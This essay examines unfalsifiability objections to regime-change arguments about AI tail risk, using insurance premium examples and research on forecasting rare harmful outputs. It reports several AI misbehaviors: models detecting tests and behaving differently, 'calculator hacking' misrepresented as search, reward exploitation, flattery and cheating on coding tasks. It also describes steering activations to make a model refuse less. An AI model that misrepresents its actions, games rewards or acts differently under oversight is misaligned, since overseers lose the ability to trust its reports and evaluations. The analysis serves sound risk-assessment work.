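# Unfalsifiability objections to regime-change arguments about AI tail risk

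## What is the dispute about?

In debates over how to insure and regulate artificial intelligence (AI), the regime-change argument holds that past losses from AI cannot show how large its worst losses could be, because the process that causes them may change. The unfalsifiability objection replies that people who argue this way accept no observation as evidence against such a change, so their argument could support any premium or restriction. Insurers face this problem when they set prices, and regulators face it when they consider restricting a system that has done little damage so far.

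Many insurers are avoiding the problem by excluding AI from their policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a press report that American state regulators approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. A few firms sell cover for AI, but they pay out at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, while lawsuits against AI developers already run into the billions. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, these firms often decide whom to cover by running simulations that estimate how often a system will err.

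### How an insurer builds a premium

A manufacturer usually knows what a product cost before selling it. An insurer sells a promise to pay for certain events and learns the cost afterwards, so it has to price the promise from estimates. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for actuaries (the specialists who price insurance), add up four of them: losses, the expense of settling claims, the expense of selling and running policies, and a profit that rewards the insurer for putting its capital at risk. With the two kinds of expense merged into one term, and the profit treated as a charge for bearing risk, the sum is:

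premium = expected loss + risk loading + costs

The expected loss is the average loss per policy, which equals the frequency of claims multiplied by their average size. In the textbook's example, an insurer has 2 million policies and receives 100,000 claims totaling $300 million. The frequency is 5 percent and the average claim is $3,000, so the expected loss is $150 per policy. Customers pay $200 on average, which leaves $50 for everything else.

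The risk loading is the part of the premium above the expected loss that pays for uncertainty and the cost of capital. An insurer facing a large risk can turn the customer away, buy reinsurance, or charge extra, and the actuarial paper *Risk Loads for Insurers* calls the extra charge the "risk load". IRMI's *The Evolution of Commercial Insurance Pricing* describes early rules of thumb that added 2.5 or 5 percent to the expected loss, and a later approach, due to Stewart Myers and Richard Cohn, that ties the charge to what the insurer's investors expect to earn. The loading can be tiny for a large insurer with many small policies. IRMI's *Fair Premiums Risk Margins and Solvency Considerations in Commercial Insurance Pricing* explains that it grows when the insurer is small or the sums it might have to pay are very large.

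To estimate the expected loss, insurers start from the loss record, meaning the claims and damage observed over a stated period and number of insured systems. They do not assume that the future will repeat it. Werner and Modlin list inflation, new laws and a changed mix of customers among the reasons to adjust past figures before using them. Actuaries can usually measure these changes, but the regime-change objection would require an adjustment whose size cannot be estimated from the loss record, which makes it much harder to justify in a rate filing. A sceptic would hold such an adjustment to the standard in an older textbook, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Ratemaking* (2001), that the accuracy of a rate "will be judged in the cold light of actual loss experience."

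There is almost no record of insurance claims for AI agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring them, uses scenarios to set the size of losses because "systematic agent-insurance claim histories do not yet exist." Public databases of AI incidents are a poor substitute. Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen found that reported incidents and court cases grew by between 29.7 and 62.2 percent a year across four databases. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, he warned against treating those figures as estimates of loss because they also reflect wider use of AI and changes in reporting. Known losses also vary enormously in size, and CSIS concludes that without a stable average loss "the premium is a guess." Its examples include a chatbot error that cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars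 and a copyright settlement that cost the AI developer Anthropic $1.5 billion.

### Tail risk, common shocks and regime change

An insurer covers a thousand houses beside a river. Every year a few dozen owners claim for kitchen fires and burst pipes, and the yearly total hardly changes. About once a century, the river floods the whole valley. The flood is a tail risk, meaning a risk of losses that are very rare and very large compared with ordinary ones. It is also a common shock, meaning one event that hits many policies at once. A gas explosion that destroys a single house is also rare and expensive, but it isn't a common shock, and the premiums from the other 999 houses can pay for it.

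If developers pave the hills upstream, rain runs off into the river faster, and floods that used to come once a century may come once a decade and rise higher. This is a regime change (or shift), meaning a change in the process that generates losses, so that past frequencies and sizes no longer describe future ones. On the day the paving is finished, the insurer's claims do not yet show any change.

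When a record is short, people easily mistake a rare event for a regime change. If the chance of a flood is 1 percent each year and nothing upstream ever changes, a valley has a 60 percent chance of going fifty years without one. The first flood in an insurer's files would then surprise the insurer, even though the river had not changed. Statisticians use extreme value theory to estimate events rarer than any in the sample, but the standard methods assume that the process stays the same.

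The river insurer can send an engineer to measure the run-off and learn about the shift before any house floods. A large part of the disagreement is whether anyone can do the equivalent for AI.

The common shock that insurers talk about most with AI is a fault in a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which many companies build their own products. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list six conditions that a risk should meet before private insurers can carry it, including that losses are independent and that the largest possible loss is limited. They compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and identified dependence on shared models as the clearest new problem, because one failure in a shared model can produce claims against many insurers at once.

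### A worked example

The same example will serve throughout. An insurer covers companies that run AI agents, which are AI systems that take an instruction in ordinary language, plan the steps and carry them out with little or no human oversight. Observed losses average $1,000 per policy a year. Some people fear a shift, perhaps because a new version of a shared model behaves differently, that would cost $1 million per policy. Write q for the probability that it happens in a given year. All the figures are invented and round. The expected loss per policy is then

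$1,000 + q × $1 million

It comes to $2,000 if q is 0.1 percent and $11,000 if q is 1 percent. The loss record is the same in both cases, so the $9,000 difference comes entirely from q, which nobody has estimated from claims.

The size of the feared loss is no better constrained than its probability. If the expected loss was $1,000 before the feared loss is counted, a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million raises it to $11,000, but so does a 10 percent chance of losing $100,000 or a 0.01 percent chance of losing $100 million. In general, for any figure T above $1,000 and any probability q above zero, a feared loss of (T − $1,000) ÷ q makes the total expected loss T. The sceptic's complaint, in its simplest form, is that an insurer could find a shift to match whatever it wanted to charge, whether $50,000 or $500,000.

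Capping the payout at $1 million per policy removes some of this freedom, because the loss can no longer grow without limit, leaving only q in dispute. But q alone can still put the expected loss anywhere between $1,000 and about $1 million. An insurer that ignores the shift and charges for an expected loss of $1,000 is assuming that q is zero, which the claims have not established either.

The risk loading can raise the premium even more. Suppose the insurer has 1,000 such policies and q is 0.1 percent. If the feared loss struck companies independently, the insurer would pay about one $1 million claim a year, which the extra $1,000 in each premium would cover. If it strikes all of them together, the insurer pays nothing extra in 999 years out of 1,000 and $1 billion in the other. The expected loss is the same, but to be sure of paying in full, the insurer needs access to $1 billion every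 year. If investors charge 5 percent a year for the risk, that costs $50 million, or $50,000 per policy. The old rule of thumb would have set the loading at 5 percent of $2,000, or $100. Real insurers spread their capital over many kinds of business and would pay less than $50,000. But the charge in this calculation depends on the size of the loss and does not fall as q falls. A shift that everyone considers very improbable can therefore account for most of the premium if the insurer insists on being able to pay for it.

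*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers, AI researchers and academics, proposes a method for pricing AI agents that leaves room for such a charge. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues multiply the size, probability and volume of losses by factors for the system, the industry and "accumulation risk", insurers' term for losses that pile up from a single cause. They think accumulation risk is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but they expect that to change quickly. An insurer that raises its prices today because of that expectation is relying on a forecast about the process that produces losses, and a customer may fairly ask what that forecast is based on.

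### The two arguments

People who make the regime-change objection argue that AI systems gain new abilities and uses within months, and that thousands of companies depend on the same few models. In their view, a record of small losses therefore comes from systems and conditions that may be gone when the worst loss occurs, so an insurer that prices from that record alone will charge too little and hold too little capital.

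Trout and colleagues hold a version of this view. They say that the length of task agents can complete unaided doubles about every four months, and that over 80 percent of business deployments rely on just three model providers. They still want insurers to base prices on evidence, by testing each system and using the results in place of the missing claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that advanced AI would kill everyone, make a far stronger claim of the same type. They divide the future into the time before AI can overpower humanity and the time after, and say that methods that worked in the first period have to work on the first attempt in the second.

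Sceptics reply that anything might change, so a warning of change deserves belief only if it follows from a theory that also makes predictions people can check now. They argue that if a year with few losses is taken to precede the shift and a year with heavy losses is taken to begin it, no loss record could ever lower an insurance premium, and the premium would reflect the underwriter's fear.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue against Yudkowsky and Soares that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones. The argument is stronger on some meanings of "unfalsifiable" than on others. The three are not neutral, since they run a company whose work, by their own account, critics accuse of endangering the world. But their demand is moderate. They do not ask for proof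 that a dangerous superintelligence already exists, and they accept that flattery of users and cheating on tasks, which current systems already display, are real risks. Their objection is to a prediction of extinction, and it applies only partly to an insurance premium, because an insurer does not need a theory of doom to worry about a faulty update to a model that all its customers use.

### Possible, likely, and enough to justify a price

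Much of the dispute comes from conflating three claims: that a regime change is possible, that it is likely, and that it justifies a particular price or rule.

Saying that a shift is possible means that its probability, q, is above zero. Hardly anyone disputes this, but it implies only that the expected loss is above $1,000 by some unknown amount. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without a specific reason to suspect the coworker.

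Anyone who says a shift is likely is making a claim about the size of q and needs evidence for it. That evidence could come from tests of the systems, knowledge of how they work, or other technologies that changed in a similar way. A vivid description of how the shift might unfold can show that it is possible without raising q far above zero.

Whether a shift justifies a price also depends on the size of the loss. A shift with q at 0.1 percent is unlikely, yet it doubles the expected loss in the example. A shift that has an even chance of happening and would cost $200 per policy adds only $100 to the expected loss. The probability of a shift is therefore not enough for a sceptic to show that the premium is too high, or for a worried underwriter to defend a particular figure.

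Deciding whether to impose a rule also requires comparing the losses it would prevent with those it would cause. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that predicts AI will develop much as earlier technologies did, argues that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if that prediction is right. Suppose a regulator could prevent all the losses in the example by banning the agents for a year, at a cost to each company of $20,000 in lost work. The ban would save each company $11,000 if q is 1 percent, which is less than it costs, and $31,000 if q is 3 percent, which is more. The case for the ban would be stronger if it also prevented harm to people outside the insurance contract, or if the regulator gave extra weight to the worst outcome.

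## Why might past AI failures fail to predict the worst ones?

Researchers can now forecast some rare AI failures that no test has produced, and their forecasts are often good. People who make the regime-change objection can accept this, and their objection is harder to answer if they do. They can grant that a forecast is accurate for the model and users that supplied the data, and still doubt that it applies to the model and users behind the worst loss.

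### Forecasting a failure that no test has found

Developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while the public sends popular models billions a day. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million responses, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss it, but a service that handles a million queries a day will give one a day on average. The model and its users are the same as before and only the number of queries has grown, so this isn't a regime change.

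Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast such failures from a small test. Most of them work at Anthropic, and they tested Anthropic's models. Language models choose words partly at random, so the same query can get 99 refusals and then a dangerous answer. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that one response to it shows a given behavior, such as giving instructions for making a poison gas. A tester learns little about p from a single refusal, but measuring p shows how close the query came to producing the behavior.

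Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest p. Among 100,000 queries, the riskiest should lie at about the top 0.001 percent of all queries. A test of 1,000 contains nothing that extreme, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate. They begin by converting each p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p but has no upper limit, so a line drawn through the scores can never forecast a probability above 1. Write S(ψ) for the share of queries that score above ψ. For the highest scores, they assume a straight line:

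log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest test scores, and a is negative because higher scores are rarer. For a deployment of n queries, setting S(ψ) to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the score of the worst query, ψ = −(log n + b) ÷ a. Reversing the conversion gives the forecast, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

As a made-up example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the tenth-highest p is 0.1 percent and the highest is 1 percent. Their scores are −1.93 and −1.53, so a query that is ten times rarer scores about 0.41 higher. (For simplicity, this uses a line through two points instead of the fit to ten.) The worst of 100,000 queries in deployment is a hundred times rarer than the worst in the test, so its score is two steps higher, at −0.72. That converts back to a forecast that this query will produce the behavior in about 13 percent of attempts, compared with at most 1 percent for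 any query in the test.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) compares its main result to the central limit theorem, the reason that averages of very different kinds of data follow the same bell curve. Under weak conditions, the largest values in a sample also follow a common family of curves, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the formula. Among values above a high threshold, the share that exceed it by more than y is approximately

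(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and very extreme values stay fairly common. If ξ is negative, there is a maximum that no value can pass. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and the logarithm of that is a straight line.

Jones and colleagues therefore assume that their scores have a Gumbel tail, meaning that ξ is zero. They argue for this partly by comparing a search through more queries for a harmful answer to training a model for longer, which reduces its errors along a predictable curve. If ξ were positive, their line would understate the risk of the worst queries, and ten points are too few to rule out a positive ξ with confidence. They acknowledge that the forecast depends on which queries happen to be in the test, and that a small test may not reach the extreme part of the tail.

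### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues took 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 queries designed to elicit each answer. They divided these into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, then used each evaluation set to forecast the highest p in the deployment. To save computing, they usually measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, though a model could phrase the same information in many other ways.

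The Gumbel method's forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a log-normal baseline. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries largely determine its forecast for extreme ones. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model and for an insurer deciding what to charge.

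The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If that average and the 72 percent cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method did better in a smaller experiment, where its average error was a factor of about 1.5. That experiment sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword.

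Jones and colleagues used fixed sentences because measuring the probability of any harmful answer takes an enormous number of samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, April 2026) describes a method that needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition. The researchers alter a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that refuses less often, collect its answers, and use another model to judge which are harmful. They then weight each harmful answer to correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to give an answer, that answer counts for one hundredth. The weighted average estimates how often the original model would give harmful answers. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

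Their results also show that a single answer can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful questions when the researchers took only its most likely response. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the questions.

To forecast the risk from new queries, Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions, which made 7,725 queries. They assigned 30 percent at random to an evaluation set and treated the other 70 percent as the deployment. If F is the share of evaluation queries whose probability of harm is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the threshold is

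1 − Fⁿ

With F at 99.9 percent and 1,000 new queries, the chance is 63 percent. They report that such forecasts reliably approximated the risk in the deployment set at several thresholds.

This was a fairly easy test. If they split the paraphrases one by one, as their description suggests, nearly every question had versions in both sets. They also read F directly from the evaluation set without fitting a curve to its tail, so the formula assigns zero probability to any query worse than all those they evaluated. That is a serious gap for an insurer worried about a loss larger than any in its files.

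### The assumption that carries the forecast

Both studies draw evaluation and deployment queries from the same distribution and keep the model fixed. A random split of one collection guarantees the shared distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and say they did not study what happens when it fails, although attackers adapt to a model and users find new settings for it. They also tested deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the evaluation set, far short of billions of queries.

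A tail probability is defined only for a specified set of inputs. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often 12 models produce extremely long or repetitive output, which is costly for whoever runs the models. Their method estimates the probability of this rare event in stages. If 10 percent of prompts pass a first threshold of severity, 10 percent of those pass a second, and 10 percent of those pass a third, the final event has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The estimates varied substantially with the model and with how the prompts were generated. The researchers call their results "controlled reference measures" and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

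If an insurer estimates a river's hundred-year flood from records made before the valley was paved, a longer record from that period would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't make it apply to the valley as it is now. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives three requirements for inferring how a system will behave in use from how it behaves in tests: enough data, test inputs that represent real ones, and results that generalize beyond the particular items tested. Collecting more of the same data helps only with the first.

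### Different users and tasks

The risk from a model can change a great deal when people word their requests differently, even if the model stays the same. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had less than a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of 25 paraphrases, none of them designed as an attack, the chance was 19 percent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that both deliberate attacks and unplanned changes to inputs can make catastrophic failures significantly more common.

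The best evidence on how much changing use matters in practice comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an older model, remove its last answer and have a new model write a replacement. They use the amount of misbehavior in the replacements to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent conversations, and by a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Using older data from other users made the forecasts less accurate, but they were still useful.

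That supports the sceptics, though it concerns fairly common failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the method is limited to behavior that occurs at least once in 200,000 messages. A change in use that doubles the rate of a common error could raise the rate of a much rarer one by far more, and these experiments could not detect that increase.

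More data would reveal this kind of shift if the data came from the new users and tasks. Suppose the companies in the worked example first use agents to sort email and later let them make payments. Claims from the payments will eventually enter the loss record. If the early claims are small, the insurer can raise its price in time, but it can't if the first claim is the $1 million loss.

### A more capable or more autonomous successor

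Some of what is known about a model still applies to its next version. Williams and colleagues studied 20 kinds of misbehavior across four GPT-5-series releases, using about 1.3 million conversations. When the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 percent of the time. In the categories where they could compare their method with OpenAI's older tests, their method was right 92 percent of the time and the older tests 54 percent. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same did about as well overall as their method, because many of the rates hardly changed.

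Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimate that a perfect simulation would have kept their worst error to a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking is a minor fault, but an error of that size would greatly affect an insurance premium. If an insurer in the worked example put q at 0.1 percent and the true value was 2.1 percent, the expected loss per policy would be $22,000 instead of $2,000.

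Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. According to Williams and colleagues, running GPT-5.1 on its predecessor's conversations would have revealed the problem, but collecting more of the predecessor's answers would not have. An insurer with access to a new version can therefore learn about some changes in behavior before any customer makes a claim.

Testing a new model on its predecessor's conversations works less well when the new model can do things the old one could not. Conversations with a model that only drafts refunds contain few occasions to send money to the wrong account. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden changes in what a model is able or allowed to do. They add that if a new ability brings a tail risk that old conversations do not trigger, better sampling of those conversations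 will still miss it. OpenAI also simulated its own staff using GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, starting from 120,000 records of GPT-5.4 doing such work, and found the newer model more misaligned in most categories. The simulation detected that change because coding agents were already in use, and it could not have done so for a task that nobody had yet given to an agent.

### Behavior that depends on whether the input looks like a test

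Some models can distinguish tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and they may respond differently to each. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use. It labeled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the conversations from each group of traditional tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ones. It also reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62 to 76 percent of cases in tests for misaligned behavior, compared with 0.12 percent in real use.

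A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily behave better in it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measured several forms of evaluation awareness in openly available models and found them only weakly related, with 1 of 15 correlations statistically significant. A high detection rate is therefore a reason to check a test result against real use, but does not by itself show that the result is wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts how often Beam, a language model, states that it is being tested, but cautions that a model can be aware of a test without saying so.

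If an AI system behaves differently when it recognizes a test, test results are affected far more than claims. Claims come from real use, so a loss record already includes behavior that a recognizable test would miss. Insurers are most exposed if they use tests to replace missing claims, as Trout and colleagues recommend. Running 100,000 recognizable tests instead of 1,000 would give them a more precise estimate of how the system behaves in tests, but not of how it behaves in real use. Data from real use would correct the estimate if the bad behavior occurs in ordinary work. If it occurs only when an agent has an unusual opportunity, such as unsupervised access to a large account, both tests and claims could show no problem until that opportunity arises.

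### Many systems failing together

The formula 1 − Fⁿ treats each query as a separate draw, much as a simple insurance premium treats each customer as a separate risk. A fault in a shared model breaks that assumption. Leung and colleagues found that such a fault meets some of their conditions for insurability. It occurs at random, customers do not control it, and insurers can partly estimate its probability from the outage reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish. But the largest possible loss grows with the number of users, and customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case.

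Such a failure reflects a regime change only if the companies' dependence on the model has grown. If it hasn't, the record may be too short to contain a failure of this kind. Trout and colleagues expect the danger to grow as businesses rely more on a few providers, connect agents to one another and give them higher-stakes work. They also say traditional actuarial methods help least with this part of the premium.

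Adding customers does little to reveal the risk that a model they share will fail them all at once. An insurer that watches 1,000 policies for a year has 1,000 chances to see a loss that strikes companies independently, but it has watched the shared model for only one year. Another 1,000 customers on the same model would double the possible loss without lengthening that record. More years of claims would help if the model and the companies' dependence on it stayed the same. But the conversations that Williams and colleagues studied span only August 2025 to March 2026 and come from four successive releases.

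## In what sense is the regime-change objection unfalsifiable?

When sceptics call a warning of regime change unfalsifiable, they may mean any of four things:

- no observation could ever conflict with it;
- no observation could conflict with it before the disaster;
- its supporters rewrite it whenever a prediction fails;
- it has so far predicted the same things as its rival.

A warning that fits every possible observation gives an insurer no reason to charge one price over another, and a warning that its supporters keep rewriting deserves less trust with each revision. But a true warning may be impossible to test before the disaster, or its predictions may match its rival's for everything observed so far. These last two problems make a warning hard to check, but they don't show that it is wrong or empty.

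### Claims that fit any loss record

In *Science*, a lecture on his own work, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) traced his idea of falsifiability to Vienna in 1919. He had worked there with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behavior by feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who dies trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt the rescue. Popper could think of no human behavior that the theory would fail to explain. He came to see this as a weakness, although Adler's admirers considered it the theory's great strength.

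Observation could refute Einstein's theory of gravitation in a way that it could not refute Adler's theory. Einstein's theory predicted that stars seen near the sun would appear slightly out of place, which astronomers could check by photographing them during an eclipse. If the stars had appeared in their usual positions, the theory would have been wrong. Popper concluded that a good theory forbids certain things, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. He also thought that testability comes in degrees.

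The claim that AI agents may one day cause far larger losses is consistent with any outcome in any particular year. That doesn't make it false. Popper said he was not asking when a theory is true, and he thought much of what Freud and Adler said was important and might one day become testable. But the claim doesn't help an insurer choose a value for q, the yearly probability of a shift in the worked example, because it is consistent with every value.

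An underwriter who counts quiet and heavy years alike as signs of a shift makes Adler's mistake, and she also breaks a rule of probability. What she believes today must equal the average of what she expects to believe after seeing next year's claims, weighted by the chance of each result. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the process has already shifted, and a 20 percent chance that next year's claims will be heavy. If heavy claims would raise her estimate to 30 percent, light claims must lower it to 5 percent:

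0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

If a forecaster plans to raise her estimate after a bad year and leave it unchanged after a quiet one, either her estimate is already too low or her plan is wrong. A quiet year lowers the probability that a regime change has already happened, but it may be very weak evidence about whether next year's model could bring one.

### Claims that only the disaster could test

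Suppose an engineer warns that a levee will fail if the river rises above six meters. The river has never risen above five, so the records are equally consistent with her warning and with the claim that the levee would hold. Her warning is precise enough that a single rise above six meters could refute it, but the town can't test it that way without risking a flood.

Sceptics about AI catastrophe admit they face the same difficulty. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* grants that it may be too late by the time there is concrete evidence. It adds that governments still have to choose their priorities and, for example, don't worry much about alien invasions.

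Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness is little evidence of its goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues replied that the theory would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, yet millions of people use these systems every day and rarely, if ever, catch one doing so. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line annotation of their essay, forum writer S.K. answered that no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model that destroyed humanity would gain nothing and its failure to try is unsurprising. A commenter replying to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum added that dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are very capable, and that when researchers do produce it in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial.

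The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo offers a way to judge how much evidence this good behavior provides. In her account, a claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and would very probably have agreed less well if the claim were false. If S.K. is right, friendly conversations are not a severe test of the claim that more powerful AI will be safe, because a dangerous model would have been friendly too. A year of small insurance claims involving agents that sort email is not a severe test of whether agents that make payments will be cheap to insure, either.

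If dangerous and harmless models would behave alike today, as S.K. argues, then today's behavior is not evidence of danger either, and the case for danger has to rest on something else.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that the disaster would come without warning. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which could not wipe out humanity. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, in which the systems can resist control in some circumstances but developers can still see and correct problems. As evidence that correction works, they point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Another commenter on the same forum pointed to early humans, who were more intelligent than other animals for a long time before a further jump in intelligence suddenly let them dominate. If small failures come before large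 ones, as the Microsoft comparison suggests, people can test the warning in time. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from inspecting the systems.

Another of Yudkowsky's defenses is that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to them. In an earlier online argument, one of his defenders gave the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but its chance of lasting an hour is about one in a billion billion. Barnett accepted that some endpoints are predictable but said nobody had given him a good reason to think the one Yudkowsky predicts is among them. Another participant noted that anyone who forecasts the climate of 2100 also has a forecast for 2040 and 2070. The atom example supports the critics more than its author intended, because physicists know the half-life from watching many similar atoms decay, and nobody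 has observed a superintelligence.

### Claims that change after a failed prediction

Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting their theory to events. According to the essay, the two failed to foresee language models, did not predict that such capable systems would be so easy to make friendly, and then insisted that their theory had been compatible with the evidence all along. If true, this is the essay's most damaging accusation, but it concerns the past, and the essay quotes none of the earlier predictions.

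The unfalsifiability objection is also in tension with another part of the essay. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of AI misbehavior, such as a model that cheated on coding tasks and an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, as evidence that AI systems have "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that flattery and cheating are typically human, so these cases are evidence against alien drives. If they are right, the theory has made a prediction that observations can count against, so it is not unfalsifiable in the sense of fitting everything. The two criticisms are consistent only if the theory once made predictions and its defenders later withdrew them. To show that, a critic would need to compare the old predictions with the new ones.

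Everyone revises theories, and for good reason. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because each prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the conditions. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all beliefs, arguing that people can keep any statement if they change enough of the others.

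If an underwriter predicts million-dollar claims within a year of companies letting their agents make payments, and none arrives, she can still keep her theory. She could say that the companies had a clerk approve every payment, or that they have not yet noticed the missing money. If a $1 million claim does arrive, a sceptic can likewise go on believing that the process has not changed by blaming the customer's careless settings.

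Popper thought that such a rescue is always possible and that it lowers the theory's scientific standing. Lakatos (1973) thought this too harsh in his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*. In his view, scientists work in research programs, each with a "hard core" of central claims and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. If a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and may propose an unknown planet, calculating where astronomers should look for it. Lakatos called a program progressive if it leads to predictions of new facts like this, and degenerating if its supporters only invent explanations for facts they already know. His example of a degenerating program was Marxism, whose followers predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialized society and explained afterwards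 why it had come in Russia. *Science as Successful Prediction* sets a stricter standard, under which a new theory is acceptable only if it predicts more than its rival and observation confirms some of the extra predictions.

By this standard, the underwriter's two excuses can be legitimate if she uses them to predict something. If clerks prevented the losses, companies without clerks should have had more trouble than the others, which she can check in her files. If she says only that the losses will come later, she keeps her theory without testing it against the year's results.

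Lakatos said that a new research program may need decades to produce results, and that it is not dishonest to stick to a degenerating one as long as its failures are on the public record. An insurer has less claim to such patience than physicists do, because its customers pay for the theory in their premiums every year, while physicists waiting for a theory to mature are mostly using their own time.

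### Claims that agree with their rival so far

Before co-writing the essay, Barnett made a similar complaint about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. He believed several people there put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80 percent unless the world paused development, while he put it below 20 percent. He wrote that their theories appeared unfalsifiable because they rarely made new predictions about anything that would happen before extinction.

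One opponent replied that falsifiability is symmetric. He argued that calling a theory unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying that it makes the same predictions as its rival, in which case the rival is unfalsifiable too. Another participant disagreed, giving the example of the claims that Jesus will come again and that he will not. If Jesus came tomorrow, that would refute the second claim, but nothing that happens tomorrow could refute the first. The opponent answered that each day without a return is slight evidence against the first claim, and that enough such days would come close to refuting it.

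The claim that a regime shift will come some day is unfalsifiable in the sense that no finite record can contradict it outright, whereas a single shift would contradict the claim that none ever will. How strongly an observation favors one claim over the other depends instead on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. If a quiet year is equally probable whether or not a shift is coming, the ratio is 1 and the year favors neither claim. Adding a date also removes the asymmetry in what can be contradicted. If one claim is that a shift will come by the end of 2027 and the other is that it will not, one of them will be refuted.

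A sceptic therefore can't count a quiet year as evidence against a warning that also predicted one. He may still have good reasons to think the shift improbable, but the quiet year isn't one of them. The same goes for successful warnings. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that MIRI deserved no credit for predicting that AI systems would learn to exploit their reward signals, because researchers had seen this years earlier. In a 1998 study, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. If MIRI's critics and supporters would both have made the prediction, its success isn't evidence for one side over the other.

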